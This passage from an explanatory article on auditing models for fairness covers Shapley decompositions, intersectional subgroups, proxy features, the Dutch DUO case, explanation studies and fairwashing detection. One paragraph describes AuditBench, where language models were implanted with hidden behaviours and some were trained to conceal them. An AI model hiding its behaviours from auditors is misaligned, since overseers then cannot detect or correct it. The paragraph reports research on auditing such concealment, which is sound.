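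Less extreme cases have a related problem. Suppose the lender refuses all part-time women, who are half of the women, and the 1% of men who forgot to sign the form. No woman forgot to sign. The approval rates are 0.99 for men and 0.5 for women. Among men, all the variation in approval comes from signatures, so signatures get 0.0099/0.01 = 0.99. Among women, it all comes from hours, so hours get −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. These shares imply that missing signatures cause the gap and the rule about hours reduces it, when the opposite is true.

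The result also depends on which decision the analyst counts. Counting refusals instead of approvals leaves the size of the gap unchanged but gives very different shares:

| | Signatures | Hours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, men minus women | +0.99 | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| Refusals, women minus men | −0.01 | +0.50 | 0.49 |

The shares depend on how much a feature makes decisions vary within each group, regardless of whether it helps or harms people. So a negative share for sex and age in the COMPAS model does not show that this combination protects anyone. Large shares can still suggest which features to test directly.

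### A split with significance tests

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley value twice. The first stage treats the groups as the players and divides a measure of the model's performance between men and women. The difference between the two groups' values is the ordinary gap divided by a baseline rate, so this stage adds no new information. The second stage divides each group's value among the features, and a feature's share of the gap is the difference between its contributions to the two groups' values.

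They tested this on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Their measure was the true positive rate, the fraction of actual high earners whom the model identifies. It was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. On their scale, which divides by a baseline of 0.5, that is a gap of 0.482, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.407 to 0.557. The paper repeats the split with four alternatives to the Shapley value, including the equal surplus value, which is faster to compute:

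| | Shapley | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.218 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |

The differences for age, hours and marital status are statistically significant under both rules, but those for education are not. The size of a share depends heavily on the rule. Age's share, for example, is nearly twice as large under equal surplus. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues accept a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three of the five rules identify it as one. However, the five results are not independent, because one rule averages the Shapley and equal surplus values.

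Knowing how a feature affects each group separately helps in deciding what to do about a gap. If a feature raises approval rates for both sexes but more for men, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both worse off. If it helps men and harms women, reducing its influence benefits women. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues warn that differences in opposite directions can cancel, so a model with no overall gap may still treat individual features differently for the two groups. The method does not, however, give combinations of features their own contributions.

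### Two protected attributes at once

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that approves every Black man and white woman and refuses every Black woman and white man. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, the model approves half of each race and half of each sex, so checking either attribute alone reveals no gap. They call this fairness gerrymandering, whether it is intentional or accidental. According to Popoola and Sheppard, later experiments found that common methods for making models fair often equalise outcomes for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

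The methods for splitting gaps handle this model differently. The table below also includes a version of the lender that gives Black women 0.4 and everyone else 0.8.

| Method | Approves only Black men and white women | Marks down only Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Gap by sex; gap by race | 0; 0 | −0.2; −0.2 |
| Fairness influence functions, comparing the four groups | all shares 0 | all shares 0 |
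| Sobol indices: sex; race; both together | 0; 0; 1 | 1/3; 1/3; 1 |
| Shapley-Owen effects: sex; race; interaction | 1/2; 1/2; 1 | 1/2; 1/2; 1/3 |
| Group values, Black minus white: men; women | +1; −1 | +0.1; −0.3 |

Fairness influence functions compare the groups with the most and least favoured combinations of attributes. When these attributes are sex and race, everyone in a group shares both, so there is nothing to split among features if the model uses no others.

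In *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021) express fairness definitions using Sobol indices. Statistical parity for sex means that the index for sex is zero. For intersectional fairness, they require the joint index of all the protected attributes to be zero. The joint index includes each attribute's separate effect, so an auditor has to subtract the single indices to isolate the interaction. In the second model, this leaves 1/3 for the interaction.

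They also use a total index, which counts an attribute's separate effect and all its interactions. They state that if this index is zero for one attribute, intersectional fairness is guaranteed for every combination that includes it. This is true if "intersectional" refers only to interactions, but it conflicts with their formal definition, because a model that uses race and ignores sex has a total index of zero for sex but a positive joint index for sex and race.

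Some extensions of Sobol indices to correlated features can be negative. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) therefore applies the Shapley value and the Shapley interaction index to a different value function, in which the value of a set of features is the variance of the model's average output given those features. The table gives the results as fractions of the total variance.

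One fairness condition Ruess proposes is that sex and ethnicity have nearly equal Shapley values. Both models in the table satisfy it perfectly, so it does not protect against gerrymandering. His interpretation of a zero interaction is also mistaken. In his example, feature 1 determines whether the decision follows feature 2 or feature 3. Features 2 and 3 have an interaction of zero, and he concludes that the decision may be called completely unbiased with respect to that pair. But people with both features are always approved, and people with neither never are. By his own measure, the two features together account for half the variance.

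Amri-Jouidel and colleagues extend their method by splitting the outcome first by sex and then by race, which gives each of the four groups a value. In terms of approval rates, the difference between the values of Black and white men is

½ (racial gap overall) + ½ (racial gap among men − racial gap among women)

The second bracket is the interaction contrast, so the method detects gerrymandering. But for the lender that marks down only Black women, the formula gives Black men 0.1 more than white men, although all men have the same score. It also understates the gap between Black and white women, giving 0.3 instead of 0.4. With so few groups, a table of the four approval rates is easier to read and avoids these distortions.

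### Finding the worst-off group

A table becomes impractical when there are many protected attributes, so Kearns and colleagues define fairness over a large family of subgroups. For each subgroup, they multiply α, its share of the population, by β, the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. The model is fair if αβ stays below a chosen limit for every subgroup. In their example, Black women have α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, so αβ = 1/8.

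They prove that finding a violation is essentially equivalent to the standard learning problem of predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If overall approval is 50% and some rule predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + γ, then either the people the rule picks out or everyone else form a subgroup with αβ of at least γ/2. In the example, the rule "Black man or white woman" predicts every decision correctly, so γ = 1/2. The group it picks out has α = 1/2 and β = 1/2, so αβ = 1/4, which equals γ/2.

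Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every case, even if each subgroup is a simple combination such as "Black and female and over 60". But ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search a dataset on communities and crime for unfair subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes, and trained models that approximately equalised false positive rates across the subgroups. Their auditor does not need the unprotected features, which a company may keep secret.

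An auditor has to limit the family of subgroups in advance. Otherwise, after seeing the results, the auditor could define a group as the people the model gets wrong, and any imperfect model would be unfair to that group. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting.

### Small subgroups

Because the limit weights disparities by group size, a small group can suffer a large disadvantage without violating it. If a group is 1% of the population and its approval rate is 40 points lower than the overall rate, αβ is only 0.004. Variance-based measures give this disadvantage even less weight. If the overall approval rate is 70%, it accounts for less than 1% of the variance in decisions.

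Kearns and colleagues need such a weight because rates in small groups are hard to estimate. The number of records needed to estimate αβ to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the estimate of β can still be poor for a small group. If the error in αβ is 0.005, the error in β can be 50 percentage points for a group that is 1% of the population.

The same difficulty arises in an ordinary audit. Suppose a bank classifies 10,000 applicants by sex, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status. That makes 80 groups, averaging 125 people each. If the true approval rate is 70%, a 95% confidence interval for a group of 125 extends about 8 points either way. Even if the model were fair, testing all 80 groups at the 5% level would produce four false alarms on average. A standard correction for 80 tests raises the difference needed for significance to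 about 14 points, so the audit would probably miss a real disadvantage of 10 points in a typical group.

In the census example of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, the test data contained 2,862 high-earning men but only 501 high-earning women, so the variance of the estimated rate was 5.7 times as large for women as for men. Dividing the women by ethnicity would make some groups much smaller.

The usual methods for computing confidence intervals can also fail in small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is unreliable for extremely small samples. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for checking model performance in subgroups, switches to a different interval for one accuracy measure in groups of 50 people or fewer. It uses both the size of a disparity and its statistical significance to choose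 which groups to highlight, because ranking by either alone could be misleading.

Another response is to choose a measure that needs less data. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that comparing the best-off and worst-off subgroups requires estimates for all of them and becomes less reliable when some contain few people. It points to Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, a measure designed to need fewer samples. It also mentions an earlier method that steadies the estimates for small groups by combining the data with prior assumptions. This method can hide a real disparity if the assumptions pull a small group's rate towards everyone else's.

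*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) argues that developers should consider reliability when they correct a model as well as when they evaluate it, because training may otherwise adjust the model to remove gaps that exist only by chance. It cites findings that conclusions about fairness can change when researchers resample the data, and that uncertainty can reverse the ranking of models by fairness.

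An auditor who finds a suspicious subgroup can test it on data not used in the search, which removes the need to correct for every group considered. If the auditor suspects that the model uses protected attributes directly, even a tiny group can be enough, because resubmitting 30 applications with those attributes changed shows exactly how the model treats those 30 people. The small sample limits only what the auditor can conclude about other applicants.

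## Permitted features that together stand in for a protected one

Resubmitting an application with a different sex shows how a model treats sex only if the model receives sex as a feature. Many developers withhold protected attributes, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. This approach fails when the remaining features reveal the attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a CV as an example of a single feature that reveals gender, and browsing history as an example of a combination that does.

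Lenders rarely know applicants' race, so they often estimate it from a combination of surname and address to check for racial disparities (Sharma, 2026, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*). A model that receives similar information can learn to make similar estimates without anyone intending it.

### How features reveal a group

Many features that each weakly predict a protected attribute can together predict it well. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a dataset has 25 yes-or-no features that are each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, independently within each group. Guessing a person's group from one feature is right 60% of the time. Going with the majority of the 25 features is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 such features it is right about 98% of the time. An additive model can infer the group without any interactions, because each true feature multiplies the odds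 of belonging to group A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, whatever the other features are.

Other features reveal a group only in combination. In an invented town, most minority applicants live in flats in the north or houses in the south, and most majority applicants live in houses in the north or flats in the south:

| | Flat, north | House, north | Flat, south | House, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 96 | 4 | 4 | 96 |
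| Majority applicants | 4 | 96 | 96 | 4 |
| Minority share | 96% | 4% | 4% | 96% |

Exactly half of the northerners belong to the minority, as do half of the southerners, half of the people in flats and half of the people in houses. Neither feature alone helps predict the group, but together they predict it correctly 96% of the time. A lender that refused everyone in northern flats and southern houses would approve 4% of the minority and 96% of the majority. An auditor who checked each feature separately for a link with the minority would find none.

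*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) covers such cases by defining a proxy relative to a context, a set of conditions that must hold for proxy discrimination to arise. In the town, a flat indicates a minority applicant in the north and a majority applicant in the south. The paper also proves that there are no proxies under its definition if the analyst's background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute. An auditor therefore needs some information about who belongs to which group, even if the model is given none.

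### Removing an attribute's traces

Several methods for finding hidden proxies date from 2016 and 2017. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure how much a model's accuracy depends on information about an attribute, including information that reaches the model through other features. To measure the influence of race, for example, an auditor would proceed as follows:

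1. Take one of the other features, such as income, and rank the people in each racial group by it.
2. Replace each person's income with the median, across the groups, of the incomes at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint. If the person a tenth of the way up has an income of 15,000 in one group and 21,000 in the other, both get 18,000.
3. If the feature is a category, such as type of housing, move as few records as possible between categories until the groups have the same shares in each.
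4. Do this for every other feature, then run the original model on the altered data without retraining it. The fall in accuracy is the indirect influence of race.

After these changes, income has the same distribution in every group, so income alone no longer reveals race. People keep their rank within their group, however, so income keeps much of its information about repayment. Replacing income with random values would remove that information too. Adler and colleagues can also remove only part of the differences between groups, to see how accuracy changes as they remove more.

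Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee removing all of the influence, because it alters one feature at a time. In the invented town it removes none, because district and housing each already have the same distribution in both groups. The method therefore leaves the data unchanged and reports zero influence for a lender with a 92-point gap. It can also miss influence that changes decisions without changing accuracy. If the altered data lead the model to correct ten wrong decisions and make ten new mistakes, the measured influence is again zero.

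### Replacing inputs at random

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, instead break the link between one input and the rest. They replace that input with values drawn at random from the data and measure how much a chosen quantity, such as the approval rate for women, changes. In their example, a moving company's model accepts 20% of women. Randomising gender does not change that rate, but randomising lifting ability raises it. The model therefore disadvantages women through lifting ability, a criterion the company may be able to justify as a business necessity.

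The quantity of interest can also be the gap between two groups. In the invented town, randomising either district or housing alone removes the whole gap, because the lender then refuses half of each group. This method therefore finds the proxy that Adler and colleagues' method misses. Datta and colleagues write that features with a high influence on a gap are proxy variables, but in the town only the pair is a proxy, since neither district nor housing alone is associated with being in the minority.

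Replacing one input at a time does not reveal the influence of proxies that can substitute for each other. Suppose each of three features perfectly identifies minority applicants, and a model refuses anyone flagged by at least two of them. Randomising any one feature changes no decisions, because the other two still determine the outcome. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace sets of inputs, taking all the values in a set from the same randomly chosen person. Replacing two of the three features this way completely removes the gap in refusal rates between minority and other applicants. They also examined 19,537 people classified by a model that predicted income from US census data. For more than half of them, no single input influenced the classification.

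They also trained four types of income model with and without gender. Removing gender made its influence zero by definition, but the disparity between men's and women's predictions remained. It rose in two types of model, including the decision tree, where it went from 0.302 to 0.377, and fell in the other two. In an income model that received gender, marital status had more influence on the gap between the sexes than gender itself.

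### A proxy must be informative and used

A decision can use a feature associated with race without using it as a proxy for race. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) imagine a bank that serves two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank approves applicants from one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black one, it uses postcode but not race, but if it approves only applicants from the two mostly white postcodes, it uses postcode as a proxy for race.

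Their test looks at intermediate calculations inside the model, such as "the applicant lives in one of the white postcodes". A calculation counts as proxy use if it meets two conditions:

- It has a strong association with the protected attribute, in both directions. The calculation must predict the attribute, and the attribute must predict the calculation.
- It influences the decision, meaning that changing its result while leaving everything else alone can change the output.

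A person then judges whether the use is acceptable, since a business necessity may excuse it. With enough features, the inputs together will predict nearly any protected attribute, so a test for association in that direction alone would flag almost every model. Requiring the attribute to predict the inputs as well avoids this, because it will not predict all of them.

In the town, neither district nor housing alone meets the first condition, but the calculation "northern flat or southern house" meets both conditions. The test can also detect a proxy when approval rates are equal across racial groups. Suppose a bank approves applicants from white postcodes who have a strong interest in a loan, and applicants from Black postcodes who have little interest in one. If interest is unrelated to race and half of each group has a strong interest, the approval rates are equal, but the bank has still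 inferred race and offers Black applicants loans that they are unlikely to take.

The analyst has to read the model's code to find intermediate calculations. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on the relationship between inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of requirements they consider natural for proxy use. It is hard for an outside auditor to know which combination of features to suspect, but one who suspects a particular combination can still make some progress by adding it to the data as a new column, measuring its association with the protected attribute, and changing its features in submitted applications.

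### An evolutionary search in crime data

*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Machine Bias Interpretation* (Robertson et al., 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search for suspicious combinations of features. The algorithm starts with 200 random groups of features. To score a group, it shuffles all the other features, measures the remaining accuracy, and subtracts the accuracy that each member achieves alone. It keeps the small groups with high scores, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats until the best groups stop changing. After 1,000 runs, the researchers rank combinations by how often they appear, giving more weight to those with high scores.

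They applied this to three models that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US neighbourhoods from 122 statistics, including racial make-up. In a boosted-tree model, the most frequent pair was average household size and the share of residents who speak only English. The model predicted little crime where households were of average size and most people spoke only English, and these neighbourhoods were nearly 80% white. In a random forest, the top pair was the size of the urban population and the share of residents born in the state where they live. This pair identified another group of neighbourhoods with low predicted crime, which were nearly 75% white.

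Robertson and colleagues conclude that the models used these pairs as proxies for race. The evidence for this is weak. An 80% white share in the selected area is informative only if the average neighbourhood is much less white. If the average were 75%, living in the selected area would multiply the odds of being white by only 1.3. The share of English-only speakers might predict race as well on its own as with household size. Both pairs also had low interaction scores compared with the highest scores in the third model, a neural network. That network relied heavily on the share of Black residents, with little interaction, which is a simpler problem.

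Later search methods, such as SPEX and iSHAP, find groups of interacting features more efficiently, but an interaction becomes evidence of a proxy only after the auditor compares it with data on the protected attribute.

### Screening single features in 2026

Sharma's test, from November 2026, examines one feature at a time but looks for revealing values instead of an overall correlation. It divides a feature's range into regions, finds the region with the largest share of group members, and flags the feature if that share reaches

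T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the factor by which a region must multiply the odds of belonging to the group. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population. A fixed threshold of 95% would be unfair to small groups, because a group with 3% of the population would need a factor of about 614 to reach it.

Looking at regions helps because a feature may reveal membership for only some people. In one of Sharma's artificial datasets, the most revealing tenth of a feature's range contained 86% group members, but the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02. In census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and China, India and Vietnam as countries of birth that indicate Asian or Pacific Islander ethnicity. Mutual information, a common measure of association, ranked the United States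 above all three countries.

Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still together reveal the group. In the invented town, district and housing each have a factor of 1, but the pair has a factor of 24. Each of the 25 weak clues has a factor of 1.5, but eight that point to the same group have a combined factor of 25.6.

Lenders usually have to drop a flagged feature or accept the legal risk of keeping it. Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead, using a second model that calculates a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the flagged one. In data on Californians' incomes, where low education indicated one racial category, moderate to strong corrections kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that education added. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and is seeking patents on the methods.

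The correction makes the feature less revealing on its own, but it cannot reduce what the features reveal together, because the lender's model still receives the other features. Anyone who knows the formula can use them to recalculate the correction and subtract it, and a sufficiently flexible model could learn to do the same.

### What a zero attribution leaves open

If a model never receives a protected attribute, the attribute's interventional Shapley value is always zero. The lender in the invented town therefore has an attribution of zero for minority status despite its 92-point gap. The observational version can assign a nonzero value to an attribute the model doesn't use, but a zero is inconclusive there too. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, which Ferrara, one of the paper's co-authors, reprints in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical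 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

Let a feature x₁ equal −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the protected attribute be z = x₁², so that z is 1 or 4. The model's output is x₁. Both groups have an average output of zero, so learning someone's z does not change the expected output. If x₁ is already known, learning z adds nothing. The Shapley value of z is therefore zero for everyone, in both versions. But the outputs are ±1 in the group with z = 1 and ±2 in the group with z = 4. A bank that approves everyone with an output above 1.5 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

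### Predicting the group from the explanations

Mougan and colleagues propose examining the attributions of all the other features instead. They say that a model gives equal treatment if these attributions, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute. Their "Equal Treatment Inspector" tests this in four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, or take an existing model.
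2. Calculate the Shapley values of the permitted features for each person in a second part.
3. Train another model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those Shapley values.
4. Test the inspector on a third part. If it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other significantly more or less than half the time, the explanations reveal the group.

If the Shapley values are independent of the group, their sum is too. Passing the test perfectly would therefore guarantee statistical parity, but a model can have statistical parity without passing perfectly.

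The inspector has to use the attributions together. The lender in the previous section requires both savings and a steady job. People in group A have both or neither, and people in group B have exactly one, so the two attributions reveal the group only in combination. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the inspector in their main experiments. It gives each attribution a separate weight, so it can do no better than chance in this example. An inspector made of decision trees could detect the pattern.

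Using attributions instead of raw features avoids some false alarms. In a simulation, one feature was correlated with the protected attribute but irrelevant to the outcome, and the model learned to ignore it. Inspectors trained on the raw features still indicated unfairness, while the one trained on attributions correctly stayed near chance. When the researchers compared pairs of racial groups in US census data, the attributions revealed group membership better than the model's predictions did, and education contributed more to this than hours worked.

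The name "equal treatment" overstates what the test shows. In an additive model with interventional Shapley values, each attribution depends only on the person's value for that feature. If one group has lower incomes and the model uses income, the attributions will differ between the groups, even if the model treats any two people with the same income identically. The inspector detects when the features a model relies on carry information about the group. This is a reason to look for indirect discrimination, but it does not show that the model applies different rules to different groups.

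### Home checks on Dutch students

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk score for about a decade, until 2023, to help select students for home checks. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and inspectors looked for students who claimed it while living with their parents. The score's three features were type of education, age, and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses, so it did not use ethnic origin directly. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents counted as higher risks.

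In 2023 Dutch journalists reported that students with a migration background were heavily over-represented among those accused of fraud. The accounting firm PwC investigated, and in March 2024 the education minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, then compared the agency's selections with aggregate data on students' origins from Statistics Netherlands. It found that students with a non-European migration background received high risk scores and were selected more often than students of Dutch origin. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection method was discriminatory and unlawful.

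A disparity in the total score does not show that the combination of features was essential. Each feature may have been linked to origin on its own, like the weak clues in the 25-feature example, and the score could have produced the disparity by adding them up. To measure what the combination contributed, an auditor could predict origin from each feature separately and then from all three, and compare the accuracy. Agency staff also helped choose whom to visit, so some of the disparity in home checks may have come from their decisions. The finding of indirect discrimination did not depend on separating these contributions.

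## Missed bias, misleading explanations and misuse

The investigators in the Dutch case knew which disparity to look for because journalists had already reported it. Auditors often don't know what to look for. To test whether explanations help, researchers plant a bias in a model and check whether anyone can find it from the explanations.

### Looking for an unknown bias

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted biases in image models. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from children who had not reached puberty, and a model trained on these images learned to rely on the tag. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as biased only if adding the artefact to images from other classes made the model predict the class associated with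 the artefact more than 85% of the time.

Heatmaps, which are meant to mark the pixels that influenced a prediction, usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But they also tended to highlight it for normal models, which did not use it. On images without the tag, they did not reveal the biased model's bias. They were unreliable for the blurred background even when it was present.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group got a warning about possible artefacts. Some people saw heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw how much the prediction depended on named concepts, such as stripes. These are the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

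| Explanation | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning | Normal model, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more doubtful about the biased model, but the typical answer was still neutral. Explanations that showed influential training images made them equally doubtful about the normal model. People rejected the biased model only when they had both a warning and the concept method, which requires the analyst to name the suspicious concept in advance.

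Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each artefact, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from one explanation whether it came from a biased or a normal model. On new models, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time with heatmaps and 80–89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the classifier had learned from other models with the same artefact, and an auditor looking for an unknown bias has no such examples.

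Even an accurate explanation does not show which features are legitimate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses an X-ray model that relied on laterality markers, which label the left and right sides of the body. The explanation presented these markers the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs. Only someone who knew where the images came from and what radiologists examine could tell that the markers were irrelevant.

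Some results are more encouraging. In a large experiment with image models in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), explanations helped people detect bias, but not understand why a model failed in particular cases. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 variants of explanation on models that detect hate speech. The researchers replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the prediction changed. The best explanations gave more weight to these words when the change was larger, so they were good at picking out biased predictions, but they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers also supplied the list of words in advance, and anyone with such a list can do the swaps directly, without explanations.

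Varied queries may be better for finding unsuspected problems. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. They also trained some of the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with various tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write diverse prompts.

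### Do explanations help people judge fairness?

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found widespread optimism about those benefits. Many articles did not say what kind of fairness explanations would improve, or for whom. Some counted explanations as a success if they made people see a model as fairer. But people tend to judge a decision by whether it favours them, and one experiment found that explanations can increase trust even in a scenario that presents the model as unfair. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should often aim to make people see a model as fair only when it is.

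Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a harmful interaction. Their model predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

The 83 participants each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw little else. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it helped in judging fairness. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race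 or gender, a larger share than in the other two. Across all groups, only three people partly identified the rule, and nobody fully identified it.

The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the role of race and gender. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail can reassure people, but it does not show that a good explanation would fail.

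In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 participants explanations of a loan model that favoured men. Each participant saw one of several explanation formats. The explanations included the relevant feature, sex, and one of the seven examples compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they saw more bias in it. Redesigning the display so that people perceived less bias also increased trust, even though the model was just as biased and people understood it about as well.

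Anchors, an explanation format whose rules can combine several features, had the lowest comprehension score, 23.0, compared with 41.2 for LIME's bar charts. But the test asked which single feature was most predictive and which features pushed the decision each way. Those questions suit a list of separate contributions, so the low score doesn't show that people can't understand combinations of features.

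In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) told people about the bias directly. Forty-eight people made parole decisions about candidates whose criminal histories were balanced across race and sex. They decided alone, with advice presented as an AI's, and with similar advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. Regardless of direction, the average gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 19 with advice and 14 with advice and the chart. Accuracy stayed at about 60%.

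Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but their experiment provides little evidence of this. The number of decisions is a simpler explanation for the smaller gaps. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and gaps that arise by chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would have average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly the reported figures. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers to be non-significant, but the match with coin tosses suggests otherwise.

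### Masking

Explanations can also help people who want to discriminate. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) uses the term "masking" for intentional discrimination that a decision-maker disguises as a neutral result of data analysis. In the invented town of the previous section, a list of interactions could show that the combination of district and housing identifies minority applicants. A lender could use that finding to remove the proxy, or to refuse minority applicants without mentioning ethnicity.

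Masking is already illegal where intentional discrimination is, but someone has to prove the intent. An effects test doesn't require that proof, which is one reason its removal from Regulation B in July 2026 matters. Without such a test, the best evidence may be the company's own records of who requested a search for interactions, what it found and how the model changed afterwards. Regulators could require lenders to keep these records.

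Keeping search methods secret would do little good, since a company with data on its applicants' ethnicity can run its own search. Secrecy would also make accidental proxies harder to find, and Barocas and Selbst expected unintentional discrimination to be much more common than masking.

### Detecting a misleading explanation

Researchers have shown that companies can manipulate post-hoc explanations to make an unfair model look fair, a practice called fairwashing. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that such explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Explanations can still help to show that it is unfair. For example, if an explanation leads an auditor to two applications that differ only in sex but get different scores, the scores prove the unfairness without relying on the explanation.

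*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a test for fairwashing when a company explains its black-box model with a surrogate, such as a small decision tree. The auditor has the records of people who complained, the decisions they received and their group membership, and can query the surrogate but not the original model.

Suppose a bank approves 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate model built with no intent to deceive, which reproduces 90% of approvals and 90% of refusals in each group, would approve 74 men and 42 women, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 32. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect surrogate with the same error rates in both groups must understate the gap to some degree. A smaller gap in the surrogate therefore does not prove deception.

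FRAUD-Detect looks at how the errors differ between groups. Suppose another surrogate approves 60 men and 60 women:

| | Approvals reproduced | Refusals reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Honest surrogate, men | 90% | 90% |
| Honest surrogate, women | 90% | 90% |
| Suspicious surrogate, men | 75% | 100% |
| Suspicious surrogate, women | 100% | 67% |

The suspicious surrogate agrees with 80% of the bank's decisions, so its overall accuracy might not raise concerns. But it refuses men the bank approved and approves women the bank refused. FRAUD-Detect combines such differences into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

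The researchers tested this on four types of black-box model and three datasets, covering reoffending, income and bank marketing. The divergence rose as the surrogates hid more of the gap. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on the COMPAS data, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. One COMPAS model had a gap of 21.4 points between groups. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the test could present a surrogate with no gap and pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points, so it could still hide half of the disparity.

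Lowering the threshold further risks accusing honest companies, because explanations can be less accurate for one group without any manipulation. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared the quality of explanations for men and women across 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, quality measure and random seed. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of them.

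FRAUD-Detect also covers only yes-or-no decisions, two groups and statistical parity. A comparison of men with women could miss a surrogate that hides discrimination against Black women while showing Black men as worse off than they are. The auditor would have to compare all four groups defined by race and sex, with fewer records in each.

An auditor in this position can find the disparity without the surrogate. The records already contain the bank's decisions and each person's group, so the auditor can calculate the real gap among the people who complained. FRAUD-Detect tests whether the company's explanation misrepresents that gap.

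### Leaks about people in the training data

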